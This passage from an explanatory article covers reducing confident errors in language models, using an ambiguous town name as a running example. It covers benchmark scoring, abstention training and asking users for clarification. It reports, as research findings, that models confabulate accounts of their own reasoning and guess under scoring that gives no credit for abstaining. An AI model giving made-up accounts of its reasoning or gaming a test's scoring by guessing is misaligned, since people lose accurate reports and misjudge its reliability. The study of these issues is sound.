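|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 83 km | 58 photos | 109 photos | 176 photos |
| Long | 102 km | 59 photos | 99 photos | 172 photos |

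The long prompt did not help. Results with it were slightly worse on most measures, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. o3's average thinking time was only about a second longer with the prompt, which may hardly have changed how the model worked.

The retest covered the whole prompt, so it can't isolate the effect of listing candidates. Listing them seemed to help in the GeoPAVE tests, where Gemini 3 Flash made fewer gross errors when it proposed several places, but a list is useful only if it includes the right place.

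Piper's prompt may also have failed because of how she developed it. Whenever o3 got a place wrong, she asked it how it could have avoided the mistake and added its advice to the prompt. Goedecke points out that models readily make up accounts of their own reasoning, so o3 may have confabulated this advice. Only a comparison like this one could show whether the advice worked.

### Asking which place, or naming a larger one

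Asking the user can provide evidence that more reasoning can't. Someone holding the newspaper could immediately settle the choice between Connecticut and New Hampshire. But the model first has to notice that the name is ambiguous. Sedova and colleagues asked six models whether each name could mean anything else. Only Llama 3 recognised the ambiguity every time, although all six knew both meanings. For names other than those of animals and fruits, the models recognised the ambiguity in at most 53% of cases on average. The experiment didn't test whether they would ask a clarifying question unprompted.

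Users can also mislead a model. *GeoContext* (2026) gave five models photographs and a reference point half a kilometre to six kilometres from the true location. The models named the reference point in 12% to 42% of their answers. These answers were not always wrong, because the closest reference points were near enough to count as correct. Still, the result suggests that a model should ask an open question, such as whether the article mentions a county, instead of "Is this the Enfield in London?" A user who guesses "yes" could lead the model to settle on the wrong town.

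Often a model has nobody to ask for clarification. A person who wants to know where a photograph was taken usually can't tell it, and a website that rewrites news automatically may have no one monitoring it.

The model can then answer with what the candidates have in common. Nine of the ten chains about the school ended in New England, so "a town called Enfield in New England" has much better support than either town. Grouping the answers by region instead of town lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33. Accuracy can depend heavily on the precision required. In Goedecke's results, o3 with the short prompt was within 25 kilometres for 29% of the photographs and within 500 kilometres for 88%.

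Coarser answers work less well when the candidates are in different countries. If five chains led to Connecticut and five to London, no useful region would contain both. The model would do better to name both places and the detail that would distinguish them.

### What a test gives for "I don't know"

Most tests give no credit for any of these careful answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a major reason why models still guess. Suppose a right answer scores one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. If a guess has a probability p of being right, then

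expected score of a guess = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

If a benchmark gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", a guess has a higher expected score than declining to answer, however unlikely the guess is to be right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they may pass over a change that makes a model more honest about what it doesn't know.

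The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. For a chosen confidence threshold t, the penalty is t / (1 − t), so

expected score of a guess = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. "I don't know" always scores zero. The table applies the formula to the school in Enfield, treating the shares of the ten chains as probabilities.

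| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | "Enfield, Connecticut" (p = 0.5) | "New England" (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 | 0 |

The last column is based on full credit for naming the region, which would reward vagueness even when a model was fairly sure of the town. Half credit would work better here. Naming the region would then be worth 0.45 without a penalty for wrong answers, slightly less than guessing the town. With a penalty of one, naming the region would be worth 0.35 and guessing the town would be worth 0. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their division into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out intermediate answers like naming the region.

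Their 2026 paper tested whether the same four models did better when the question included the penalty for wrong answers. At a penalty of one, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models evidently adjusted, but not enough. At penalties of three and nine, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question.

Checking two answers for consistency also improved the scores at every stated penalty level, including zero. At zero, however, declining could gain nothing, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. The result at zero therefore doesn't show that declining can improve accuracy.

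Some public rankings already penalise errors, including a prominent one, the Artificial Analysis test of factual recall. Its scoring corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, so a model can score higher by declining to answer when it is more likely to be wrong than right.

### Training models to decline

Training can use the same incentives. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a method that gives a model one point for answering correctly or admitting uncertainty, and zero for answering wrongly. After this training, Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, many on obscure subjects. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. It therefore got about 18% of all questions right and 27% wrong, whereas before the training roughly three-quarters of its answers were wrong.

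If a model gets full credit for expressing uncertainty, it could earn the maximum reward by never answering. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) therefore varies the reward for declining. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The experiments included mathematics problems, which a model may decline even though it could have worked them out, whereas a model that declines a question about an obscure town is more likely to lack the fact.

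Huang and colleagues instead changed preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers. Ordinary preference training keeps rewarding the model for widening the gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one. Their method caps that gap, and sets the cap lower when the original model was uncertain. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced near-certain errors in Mistral-7B by 35% after eight passes through the data, but by only 2.4% after one pass. Most of the benefit therefore came from preventing damage that prolonged training would have caused.

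Telling a model to be cautious works poorly. In tests by Huang and colleagues, a prompt to express uncertainty removed 5.6% of the errors a Llama model made with near certainty, but also about a third of its right answers.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

These remedies differ in how well they deal with unsupported premises, invalid inferences and the reuse of either in later steps.

| Remedy | Unsupported premise | Invalid inference | Reuse |
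|---|---|---|---|
| Several fresh chains | Exposes it if the chains start from different premises | Exposes it if the chains reason differently | Stops one chain's error from reaching another |
| Self-correction | Weak, because the model checks the claim with the same knowledge | Better suited, because the model can reread the step | Weak while the old chain stays in view |
| Listing candidates | Helps if the right place is on the list | Little effect | Leaves alternatives if one candidate fails |
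| Asking the user | Can replace the premise with evidence | Little effect | Helps if the model then reasons afresh |
| Coarser answer or declining | Can keep a doubtful town out of the answer | Limits the harm without fixing the step | Gives later systems less to build on |

The hardest case is a false premise that every chain shares, because the vote is then unanimous and nothing prompts the model to ask for clarification or decline to answer. A system that runs slower checks only after a split vote would miss the error. When a gazetteer lists a name more than once, the system should therefore check its answer against the county or newspaper in the article, even if ten chains give the same answer.
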